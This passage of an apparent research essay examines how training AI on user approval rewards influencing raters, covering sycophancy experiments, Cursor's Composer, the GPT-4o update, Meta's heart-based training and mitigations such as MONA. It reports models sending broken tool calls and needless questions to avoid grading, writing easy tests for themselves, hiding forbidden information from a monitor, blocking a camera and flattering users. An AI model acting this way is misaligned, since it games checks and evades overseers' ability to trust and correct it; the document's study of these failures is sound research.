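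People in the three-week study chose a topic separately for each session, and the chatbot remembered nothing from earlier sessions, so they had little chance to grow more certain about any one decision. The database client discusses the same move for two days with an agent that does remember. The client might grow more certain over that time, but the study provides no evidence of this.

### Does certainty raise the rating?

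Agreement raises both certainty and ratings, but one need not cause the other. One can split the effect of agreement on a rating into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + (gain in certainty × rating points per point of certainty)

In the live chat about real conflicts, the chatbot's agreement raised ratings by 0.46 points and how right people felt by 1.03 points. The higher ratings could be due entirely to people feeling more right, in which case each extra point of that feeling would add about 0.45 to the rating, or to people liking being agreed with. The results fit either explanation because the experiment did not vary people's certainty separately from the chatbot's agreement.

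Other experiments suggest that the direct effect is larger. For *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4 mini. One version was instructed to put accuracy and independent judgement first, two were instructed to be sycophantic, and one had no special instructions. On five-point scales, people rated the independent version 0.64 points lower than the ordinary one for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Yet they changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions, in 36 to 39% of discussions.

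Certainty may still have mattered. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the independent version and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one, though the evidence for a difference across the four versions became borderline after correction for the number of outcomes tested. People may dislike an assistant that makes them doubt themselves, even if they don't like one that confirms their views any more for making them surer.

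The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users' stated views on 72 to 80% of test questions. So ratings like these would discourage a developer from making the ordinary model more independent, but give little reason to make it more agreeable.

People may have disliked the assistant's tone rather than its disagreement, because the instructions changed both. Pulipaka and colleagues found that telling models to put accuracy first made them colder. Such an instruction cut GPT-6 Astra's rate of sycophantic failures from 27.4% to 3.1%. But in scenarios that tested emotional support, the model failed to respond properly to the user's feelings or circumstances in 15.5% of conversations, up from 0.9%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth reduced sycophantic failures to 8.2% without making the model colder. The researchers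 had tuned this prompt on their own test and did not ask people to rate the results, so it is still unclear whether people would rate an assistant that disagrees kindly as highly as one that agrees.

In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of a chatbot's facts separately from the effects of its validation of the user, with 1,183 people and three models. One-sided facts were the main reason people became more extreme and more certain, while validation was the reason they enjoyed the conversation. An assistant could therefore make people more certain without pleasing them much more, or the reverse.

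In the three-week study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring an AI over friends and family for personal advice. A statistical analysis linked this shift to feeling understood, finding the conversations helpful and being in a better mood, but not to certainty. The analysis cannot prove what caused the shift, because people were not assigned to feel understood. But 500 other people tried all three kinds of chatbot, and the 54.6% who chose the sycophantic one also tended to say that it understood them best. They were no more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say that it gave the most useful advice.

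If a client gives a higher rating because they feel understood, the rating can still reward the agent for influencing them, since mood is part of the cognitive state θ. However, correcting the client's beliefs before the rating, for instance by showing them every missing record, would do little to change this kind of approval.

### Ratings of conversations with Claude

The experiments all used chatbots with special instructions. *Who's in Charge?* instead studied real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, in which people chose their own topics and rated the assistant only if they wanted to. A classifier flagged conversations that could leave users with a false picture of reality, with moral judgements that were not really theirs, or with actions that did not fit their values. The researchers call this disempowerment potential because they could seldom see whether the harm had occurred. The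 most common severe cases, those that could distort a user's picture of reality, made up fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations.

The pattern in conversations flagged for moderate or severe distortion of reality resembles the proposed loop. The assistant seldom made things up and far more often validated what the user already suspected, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED". The user then built on that belief. Most of these conversations became more distorted as they went on, whereas conversations in which users sought moral verdicts mostly stayed at the same level.

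In the separate set of rated conversations, those flagged for any of the three kinds of potential received a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. This was true in every subject area, so the difference doesn't simply reflect higher ratings for personal topics than for technical ones. Like an end-of-task rating, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to the whole conversation.

But the ratings don't show that changed beliefs caused the approval. Someone already convinced that a neighbour is spying on them may like it when the AI agrees, without becoming any surer. The researchers had no measure of users' beliefs from before the conversation, and did not know how the same person would have rated a more sceptical reply. Only some users rate conversations. The researchers also analysed each conversation separately, so they could not see whether a user came back the next day more or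 less sure.

They also tested whether a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies would discourage disempowering ones. On 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies, the model sometimes scored those replies above the alternatives and did not reliably steer the assistant away from them. The prompts were artificial, so the result shows a gap in the training signal but not how often it matters.

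### Where the loop remains open

| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Models give way to a user who pushes back | Shown with simulated users; no clear sign that each further message makes it more likely |
| Agreement makes people surer | Shown by random assignment for single conversations; not found over three weeks |
| Agreement raises trust and ratings | Shown by random assignment, for ratings of conversations |
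| Greater certainty raises the rating | Not tested separately; several results point to feeling validated or understood instead |
| Approval is higher where users adopt false beliefs | A correlation in conversations with Claude |

None of these studies follows the same user as an assistant agrees with them, their belief changes, and they rate finished work. The three-week study comes closest, but its participants rated conversations and received no finished work. Naveed and Fain had 198 people revise emails using an assistant's comments, but the satisfaction scores came from policy discussions with other participants. The final emails were about equally good with all four versions of the assistant.

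An experiment could test the whole loop by giving every client the same migrated database and varying whether the agent had agreed with the client's plan. It would also have to change some clients' certainty in another way, for example by showing them an outside engineer's opinion of the plan before delivery. If clients who became more certain this way also rated the agent higher, certainty would explain part of the effect of agreement on ratings. If only the agent's agreement affected ratings, the loop would depend on how clients felt about the agent.

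Such an experiment might also find that agreeing with the user lowers the agent's rating. In the studies of personal conflicts, nothing happened before the rating to prove the user wrong. In the database job, however, a skipped rehearsal can lead to missing records that the client discovers before rating the agent. A client who had become very sure of the plan might then blame the agent for carrying it out badly, while one who remembered the agent's warning might rate the agent higher for having been right.

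## Coding agents and chatbots trained on live users' reactions

Some companies already train their models on the reactions of people who use them for real work. One is Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company updates Composer, its own coding model, based on what users do after it replies.

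### Composer's five-hour cycle

Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues say that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and that a model playing the user introduces its own errors. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano gives another argument for real environments: the model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake, and then tries tricks that raise its reward there.

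In real-time training, one version of Composer works for users while Cursor's editor records how they respond. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into reward signals, adjusts the model and tests it. If the new version isn't noticeably worse at anything, Cursor releases it and starts again. One round takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version in training. Jackson and colleagues expect that using data from older versions would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

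Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. With the improved version, edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent a dissatisfied follow-up 3.13% less often, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor gives no baselines or sample sizes. If these are relative changes, a 10% rate of dissatisfied follow-ups would fall to about 9.7%.

The first two measures don't rely on users' stated opinions. A kept edit is probably better evidence of good work than a five-star rating, because the user has to keep working with the code. But a user who misses a fault will also keep the code and won't complain.

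### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the call was invalid. Composer then learned to send invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never earned a negative reward.

Suppose, for illustration, that a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, a discarded example counts as 0, and Composer succeeds with probability *p*. An honest attempt scores 2*p* − 1 on average, so a broken call, which gets the example discarded, is better whenever *p* is below one half. Discarded examples aren't used in training, so training can't reward broken calls directly. But it makes failed attempts less likely, which makes the model's other possible actions more likely, including sending a broken call.

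The failures also disappear from the developer's figures. Suppose Composer gets 50 easy tasks, of which it completes 90%, and 50 hard ones, of which it completes 20%. If it tries all of them, it completes 55 out of 100. If it breaks its calls on all the hard tasks, it completes only 45, but its success rate in the surviving data is 90%.

Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. (Jackson and colleagues don't say how they noticed the problem.) If a broken call also earns −1, an honest attempt scores better on average than a broken call whenever it has any chance of success. But if admitting that it can't do a task counts as a failure, just as trying and failing does, an agent gains nothing by admitting it.

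OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes giving the model tasks with missing access or deliberately broken tools, and rewarding it for admitting that it could not finish. On coding tasks of this kind, 17% of the new model's responses were deceptive, compared with 47% for its predecessor o3, although the two models also differ in other ways. OpenAI knew which tasks were impossible because it had built them that way. A developer training on live requests usually doesn't know which ones are impossible, and a reward for giving up could bring back the behaviour that Cursor had removed.

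### Questions instead of edits

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. It received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. According to Jackson and colleagues, a quirk in the reward meant that this incentive never reversed, and the rate of editing would fall steeply if nobody intervened. Cursor caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate, but has not published the new formula.

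When Composer asks a question to avoid a risky edit, the problem is harder to spot than a broken tool call, which is visibly an error. Developers write short, ambiguous requests, and Cursor wants Composer to ask what they mean before it changes the wrong thing. Someone reading a single conversation often can't tell whether Composer needed the answer or was avoiding the edit. Even a falling rate of edits can have an innocent explanation, such as users making vaguer requests.

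Cursor could test whether the answers to Composer's questions affect the code it writes. If Composer asks which of two formats the user prefers and then writes the same code either way, it didn't need to ask. Cursor could also compare easy and hard tasks with equally clear instructions. If Composer asks because it needs information, it should ask about as often on both, so extra questions on the hard tasks would suggest that it asks to avoid attempting them.

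Penalizing the agent for each question is a crude remedy, because no single penalty suits every task. In the made-up scoring, an edit with a 40% chance of success scores −0.2 on average. A useful answer might raise the chance to 70% and the expected score to 0.4. With a penalty of 0.3 per question, asking the useful question still scores better than editing immediately (0.1), and asking a pointless one that leads to no edit scores worse (−0.3). But if the edit has only a 20% chance of success, it scores −0.6 on average, and the pointless question is again the better choice.

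Composer learned to control which of its work Cursor graded, both by making broken calls and by asking questions. In terms of *R* = *f*(*o*, *b*, *e*, *w*), this affected whether anyone computed *R* for a task. Jackson and colleagues report no evidence that it changed what users believed, expected or wanted. They write that Composer broke its calls "deliberately", but they describe no test of intent. Their account does show that training on live users can teach a model to exploit loopholes the designers didn't foresee. Such training could also teach a model to lower users' expectations if that raised the reward, though lower expectations may have little effect on a measure such as whether an edit stays in the code.

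### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking (raising the reward without doing what its designers wanted) is a bigger risk with live users but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people trying to get work done are less forgiving, so each attempt to cheat becomes a kind of bug report. If the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is better by definition.

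Neither of Cursor's two examples fits this argument well. Users' reactions to the broken calls could not correct the model, because Cursor had discarded the examples containing them. Cursor caught the excess questions through its own monitoring, and Jackson and colleagues mention no user complaints.

The argument is stronger for faults that users run into. Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, reports that live tests catch regressions that an automatic grader misses because the output looks correct, even though developers find it worse to work with. Cursor also looks for consistent changes across several measures, which makes it harder for a model to pass by exploiting one of them. But if the code fails only in a rare case that the user never tries, all of these measures may look good, just as faulty programs often passed the students' tests in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

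### One judgement for a whole job

Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer and users to return every few hours or less often. Feedback would become rarer but "crisper", because users would judge a complete outcome instead of one edit. In March 2026, Jain expected the vast majority of development work to move to long-running agents within a year.

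A complete outcome is in some ways easier to judge than a single edit, because a user can run a finished feature, whereas the value of an edit may depend on code that doesn't exist yet. Judging the outcome is also fairer to a good plan whose first step looks odd. And an agent that has to deliver something can't put off the risky part forever.

But the agent also has more time to influence the user before the user judges its work. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes simulated training in which the final reward applies to everything the model writes during a long task, including its summaries for itself. That rule would also reward the gloomy forecast in the database job.

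A reward for the whole job is also a poor way to correct one bad step. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* points out that a single failed tool call among hundreds hardly changes the final reward, so Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the mistake and trains the model on that turn. A misleading sentence in a progress report could also escape correction if it barely affected the rating. But training would be slow to reinforce such a sentence too, so the greater danger is a message that changes the rating a lot.

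When users give ratings less often, patterns also take longer to detect. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version satisfies users 82% of the time instead of 80%. A reliable comparison requires about 6,000 ratings of each version. A thousand users who each rate ten edits a day provide that many in little more than a day. If each user rates one job every two days, collecting the ratings takes more than three weeks.

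The five-hour cycle would not fit such jobs either. By the end of a two-day job, Cursor could have updated the model nine times, so the user would be rating the work of a much older version. Cursor would have to release new versions less often or accept the risks of training on old data.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has published an account of what went wrong when it used live users' ratings in training. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

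OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the weighted mix of reward signals used to train its models. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

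A small shift in the signals' weights can be enough to make a flattering reply outscore an honest one. Suppose the main signal scores the honest reply 1 point higher, while users' clicks put the flattering reply 3 points ahead. If the main signal has a weight of 80% and clicks have 20%, the honest reply wins by 0.2 points. If the weight on clicks rises to 30% and the main signal's falls to 70%, the flattering reply wins by the same margin.

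OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the clicks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI's teams blamed the sycophancy on giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked, and that the restored version was sycophantic too. According to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on users' choices in millions of head-to-head comparisons. Removing one update therefore could not remove everything the model had learned from users' approval.

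Another Wall Street Journal article, which ziyunli quotes in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, reports that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Users still preferred the model, but they may have wanted things from a chatbot that a science test doesn't measure.

### What OpenAI's tests missed

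Before the release, OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts looked good, and so did a trial with a small share of users. The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between replies and patterns of use. OpenAI had trained the model to win the same kind of approval, so a model that had learned to please users would do well in the trial. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people in the trial were also more likely to come back every day.

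The release process included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite three employees who say the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss it.

Users began complaining as soon as everyone had the update. This partly supports Cursor's view of real users, but the complaints appeared in public posts, after the measured reactions had favoured the update. They may have come from an especially vocal group. Users may also need many conversations to tire of flattery, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the flattery to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

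OpenAI then promised to block releases over problems such as deception and sycophancy, even when trials with users look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In training GPT-5, it graded replies for sycophancy and used the grades as a reward. OpenAI reports that sycophantic replies in live traffic fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users, compared with the latest GPT-4o. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* also mentions a study by an outside research lab, Transluce, in which GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs.

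A sycophancy grade penalises only what a grader can recognise in a reply, so it would probably miss a polite, plausible forecast that makes a client expect too little. OpenAI also kept learning from users. GPT-5 launched with a router, which picks a model for each request and was trained on signals including users' preferences, their switches between models, and measured correctness.

### Later evidence from xAI and Meta

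Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, also combined user approval with more sycophancy. xAI reports that live users preferred it to the previous model in 65% of blind comparisons. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 0.07 to 0.19 in the version that reasons before answering, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*. But xAI used AI models to judge the replies in training, so live users' reactions may not have contributed to the increase.

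Meta did train on such reactions, and compared the results on live users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and gave it different weights alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users:

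| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so the 28% increase is about 280 extra hearts per million replies. Most of the visible change was a more cheerful tone, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Hearts went up while helpfulness, as scored by a reward model trained on annotators' judgements, went down. This is good evidence that training on live reactions can raise real users' approval without making replies more helpful. In a friendly chat, though, cheerfulness may be part of what the user wants.

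The goodbyes came from a correlation in the training data. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a good conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The most heavily trained version started saying goodbye when nobody was leaving, sometimes several times in a row. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Composer had learned to ask too many questions because they postponed a grade, whereas Meta's model dropped questions that kept a conversation from ending.

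Before this training, the reward model's predictions had correlated at 0.95 with changes in the number of hearts from live users, across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained on hearts. The chatbot still exploited those predictions once its reward depended on them. Meta limited the problem by choosing a lower weight for predicted hearts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness, so that a goodbye would count only where the user could reasonably expect the conversation to end.

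## Training methods that give no credit for influencing the rater

Cursor, OpenAI and Meta each corrected a reward after noticing the behavior it had produced in their models. But developers may never notice a gloomy forecast that reads like ordinary caution. Some researchers have therefore changed how training calculates the credit for each action, so that influencing the rater gets little or no credit even if nobody notices it.

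### Forecasts in place of later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed one such method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the action at step *i* with the reward at that step and all later ones:

ordinary credit = *r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …

where γ is the discount factor, here at most 1. MONA drops the later rewards and adds a forecast:

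MONA credit = *r*ᵢ + *F*ᵢ

Here *F*ᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer, who can be a person or a model, makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

Scoring every step isn't enough by itself. David Lindner, who worked on MONA, points out in an interview with Filan (2025) that developers often reward individual steps but still train on the sum of those rewards. An early step then gets credit for the later rewards it makes possible. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control the immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but not later rewards.

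### Credit for a gloomy first message

Suppose the client in the database job would rate the work 7 after an honest forecast. A gloomy first message lowers the rating the client expects to give from 7 to 3, and the pleasant surprise raises the final rating to 9. The final rating is the only reward, and γ is 1. Ordinary training credits the gloomy message with 9 and an honest one with 7.

Under MONA, the first message earns only the overseer's forecast. The result depends on what the overseer knows and is trying to predict (the numbers are invented):

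| Training | Credit for honest message | Credit for gloomy message | Gain from gloom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7 | 9 | +2 |
| MONA, overseer has seen the test runs | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| MONA, overseer cannot tell which message is accurate | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| MONA, overseer mistakes gloom for careful planning | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| MONA, overseer predicts the client's rating | 7 | 9 | +2 |

If the overseer can't judge the forecast, the agent has no reason to make it gloomier, but an agent that already exaggerates has no reason to stop. The incentive to exaggerate returns if the overseer is fooled by the forecast, or approves it only because they correctly predict that the client will be delighted. The overseer should therefore judge whether the message helps the client plan the move, without considering the rating the client is likely to give.

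The client rates the final report immediately, however, and that rating is the report's own reward *r*ᵢ. MONA therefore gives the report full credit for flattering the client or hiding a failure. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot prevent sycophancy within a single reply. For the same reason, it would not prevent the booking assistant's false confirmations.

A later paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), also describes undesirable habits in chatbots trained one reply at a time. The chatbots raised their scores by asking several questions in one reply or offering the user a list of options. Some of these habits also appeared when training covered whole conversations. These chatbots learned from a reward model's scores, without MONA's forecasts, but they show how much a system can raise its score within a single message.

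### An agent that writes its own tests

The main MONA experiment gave an agent some control over how its work would be graded. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, read a short programming problem and wrote ten tests, each with an input and the correct output. It then wrote a program, which earned a reward for the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for long code.

A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for valid inputs and correct outputs. It was not instructed to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. For example, one problem was to determine whether a triangle has two equal sides. An agent could write ten correct tests using only triangles that do, then pass them all with a program that always answers "True".

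Farquhar and colleagues used the same rewards for both training methods. Under ordinary training, the agent's credit for writing the tests also included the program's later score, which had ten times the weight of the test score. If easy tests cut the test score by 0.2 and raise the program's score by 0.4, the agent loses 0.02 and gains 0.4 after weighting. Under MONA, only the loss counts towards the credit for writing the tests.

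In ten training runs per method, agents given ordinary training earned high measured rewards, but their programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Agents trained with MONA earned lower measured rewards and wrote better programs. Agents tried the easy tests under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced this behavior.

Ten easy tests can all be correct, so Filan asked why they wouldn't earn full marks under MONA too. Lindner answered that MONA at least creates no pressure towards them, and that the scoring model probably gave thorough tests higher scores despite its instructions. The team had not tried a scorer that looked only at correctness. The result therefore depends partly on the overseer's rough ability to recognise repetitive tests as odd, and partly on what the model being trained tends to try first. The researchers had also told that model it was a "bad programmer",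 because it was already too good at these problems for training to improve it much.

The agent could cheat in the second step alone by writing a program that listed the expected answer to each test. It sometimes did this, and the penalty for long code helped discourage it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that developers can usually detect such one-step tricks more easily than tricks spread over several steps.

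### Hidden messages and a blocked camera

In a second experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

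Ordinary training taught the agent to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the stated nationality sharply reduced the accuracy of the agent's decisions, which showed that it was using the hidden information. The MONA agent's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

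The researchers then tried a different kind of approval, scoring each summary by the decision a frozen copy of the decision-maker made after reading it. The agent again learned to encode nationality in the tone, because the frozen copy responded to the tone. Removing the agent's own later rewards did not prevent this once the approval depended on the same kind of outcome.

This conflicts with hindsight ratings, which use outcomes to expose false claims. Farquhar and colleagues prefer forecasts because outcome-based feedback can reward an early step for setting up a later trick. One possible compromise is to score the database agent's final report after fully checking the records, and to score its earlier messages using only forecasts.

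A third experiment used a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects the first box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. Planning further ahead made agents more likely to do this. Using the original project's data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that a neural network exploited the camera in 91.5% of trials after ordinary training. After MONA, it did so in none and behaved as the designers intended in 99.9%.

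Those figures rely on an overseer with perfect foresight. Heath replaced it with simple models trained to predict intended and unwanted behaviour. The best agent never exploited the camera in the test, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. The results come mostly from single runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, the pilot is better evidence of how hard it is to learn useful approval than of whether a learned overseer is safe.

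### The price of understandable plans

Developers using MONA must find an overseer who can judge each step before its consequences appear. Lindner suggests letting an agent work for an hour instead of a day and then asking whether its approach is good. More generally, he would choose the longest step in which the agent couldn't do serious harm or set up something irreversible. For the database job, even an hour might be too long, because in that time the agent could send the gloomy forecast and benefit from the client's reaction.

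MONA can still reward teaching and justified warnings if the overseer sees their value, but it discourages plans whose early steps look pointless. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a game that included a move top players at first thought was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made this move hard to learn. Filan thinks the move is a poor example because experts soon saw some sense in it, but says that some of AI's unusual opening moves in Go made sense only after about ten more moves.

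An agent can still surpass its overseer, since judging an idea is often easier than coming up with it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the trained agent performs at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the result that expert could expect after taking over at the next step. The proof assumes perfect training, and performance means only the reward the developers measure.

Richard Ngo objected to this kind of training in 2020 because the overseer judges an action by imagining what it will lead to, and can be fooled in that imagined future too. In the example Filan recalls, an AI starts writing a book that will turn into pro-AI propaganda, and the overseer approves the first paragraph because they expect the book to sell well. Filan thinks the danger is greatest when an overseer can predict a good result but not how it will come about. Lindner thinks this is unlikely when a person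 thinks through the plan, but agrees that it could happen with a prediction market, where traders might predict a high score without revealing the trick behind it.

An action that looks good for other reasons can accidentally set up a later trick. MONA therefore removes the incentive to set up such tricks but does not guarantee honest behaviour. Shortening the horizon also does not remove every incentive to influence people, as Carroll and colleagues showed with clickbait.

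In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still monitor them and correct bad rewards. Ordinary training from human feedback already resembles MONA when it scores one reply at a time. Lindner said in June 2025 that the team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations, and that better agents would make such experiments easier.

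### Paying only for effects on the job

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, had earlier proposed removing one route to a reward while leaving the others open. They call part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily say what they want it to be, and if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example. In the database job, the client's beliefs, expectations and wants could count as delicate:

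```
message ───────────→ job ───→ rating
   │                 ↑           ↑
   └──→ client's state ──────────┘
```

A message can improve the rating by improving the job, by changing the client's state, or by changing the client's state so that the client does something that improves the job. A path-specific objective gives credit only for the first. It compares the chosen action with a default action, but holds the client's state at what it would have been after the default:

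credit = *R*(job after action, client after default) − *R*(job after default, client after default)

If the default is an honest message, the gloomy forecast changes only the client's expectations, and the job stays at 7. The forecast's credit is therefore 7 − 7 = 0, whereas the ordinary comparison gives 9 − 7 = 2.

The same calculation can also deny an agent credit for good advice. Suppose a client would give a rating of 5 if some records were lost, but the agent's accurate warning leads the client to make a backup, which saves the records and raises the rating to 7. The calculation fixes the client's state as if there had been no warning, so the client makes no backup and the agent gets no credit for the warning. An agent that made the backup itself would get credit for the 2 extra points. This objective would therefore favour doing things for clients over explaining things to them, and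 a tutor whose whole purpose was to change a pupil's beliefs might get almost no credit.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1 and a short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. Ordinary training favours the push. The path-specific agent takes the long path, because its reward is calculated as if the person were still blocking the short one. But if the person falls in for some other reason, or the agent pushes them by accident, it takes the short path. Likewise, an agent that had accidentally changed a client's priorities could still take advantage of the change.

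The developers need to separate the delicate part of the world, here the client's state, from the rest and estimate how it would have developed under the default. They could simulate the client with a trusted agent, use a rule for how clients usually change, or freeze the client's current state. Over several steps, experiments alone cannot isolate the effect that doesn't pass through the client, so the calculation needs further assumptions or a simulator. Freezing the state is easiest, but it also ignores changes that would have happened anyway.

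Removing the incentive is safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a case where harm was likely, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the recommender showed them. Path-specific training slowed this drift without noticeably reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But preferences kept shifting, and even random recommendations shifted them somewhat. A system that made accurate recommendations would keep showing users the same subjects, and so narrow their interests without any reward for doing so.

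### Penalising changes in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to measure how a recommender would shift users' preferences before it was deployed, and to include those shifts in its objective. They trained a model on past lists of recommendations and users' choices, then used it to predict how preferences would develop under a new recommender. This prediction requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.

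The objective also needs some idea of which changes are acceptable. The researchers used two rough reference points: the user's initial preferences, and the "natural" preferences the user would develop if the recommendations were random. Instead of scoring an item only by the user's current preferences, they scored it by all three:

score = *V*(current) + *V*(initial) + *V*(natural)

A recommender can then no longer get a high score just by making users like what they would otherwise have disliked. The simulated users made more predictable choices when they held certain preferences, which made it profitable to move them there. The table gives the total value of the recommendations over a simulated user's interactions, with full knowledge of how the users changed:

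| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement but drove users towards a narrow set of preferences. Judged by their initial preferences, what users ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The one-step recommender also shifted users' preferences, though less. With the penalty, the long-term recommender left users much closer to both reference points.

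Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but the drop from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%, which a company might not accept. The increase in the sum is also partly to be expected, because the penalised system was trained on it. The better evidence is that the simulated users' preferences stayed closer to where they would have been without the system's influence.

A developer wouldn't know users' true preferences, so the researchers repeated the training inside their learned model. On the actual simulated users, the penalty raised the sum from 3.36 to 15.52. The learned model's estimates were 7.17 without the penalty and 15.15 with it, so the harmful recommender's score was much too high, but the two recommenders were still ranked correctly.

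In the database job, the penalty would work well against the agent that promotes dashboards. If the client's preferences would not have changed naturally, persuasion followed by a dashboard is worth 8.5 to the changed client but 3.5 by each of the other two standards, an average of 5.2. Rebuilding the sales report without persuasion averages 8. However, like Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence, the method would also penalise an honest argument for dashboards.

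If the developers extended the method from preferences to expectations, the gloomy forecast would still earn some credit. It would raise the current rating to 9 and leave the other two at 7, for an average of 7.67, compared with 7 for an honest forecast. The incentive would fall from 2 points to 0.67 but not to zero, because the work is no worse by the client's original standards. Giving the current rating no weight would remove this gain, but would also ignore anything the client had legitimately come to want. The accurate warning would still earn its full 2 points if the saved records are worth as much by all three standards, so this method rewards some advice that a path-specific objective would not.

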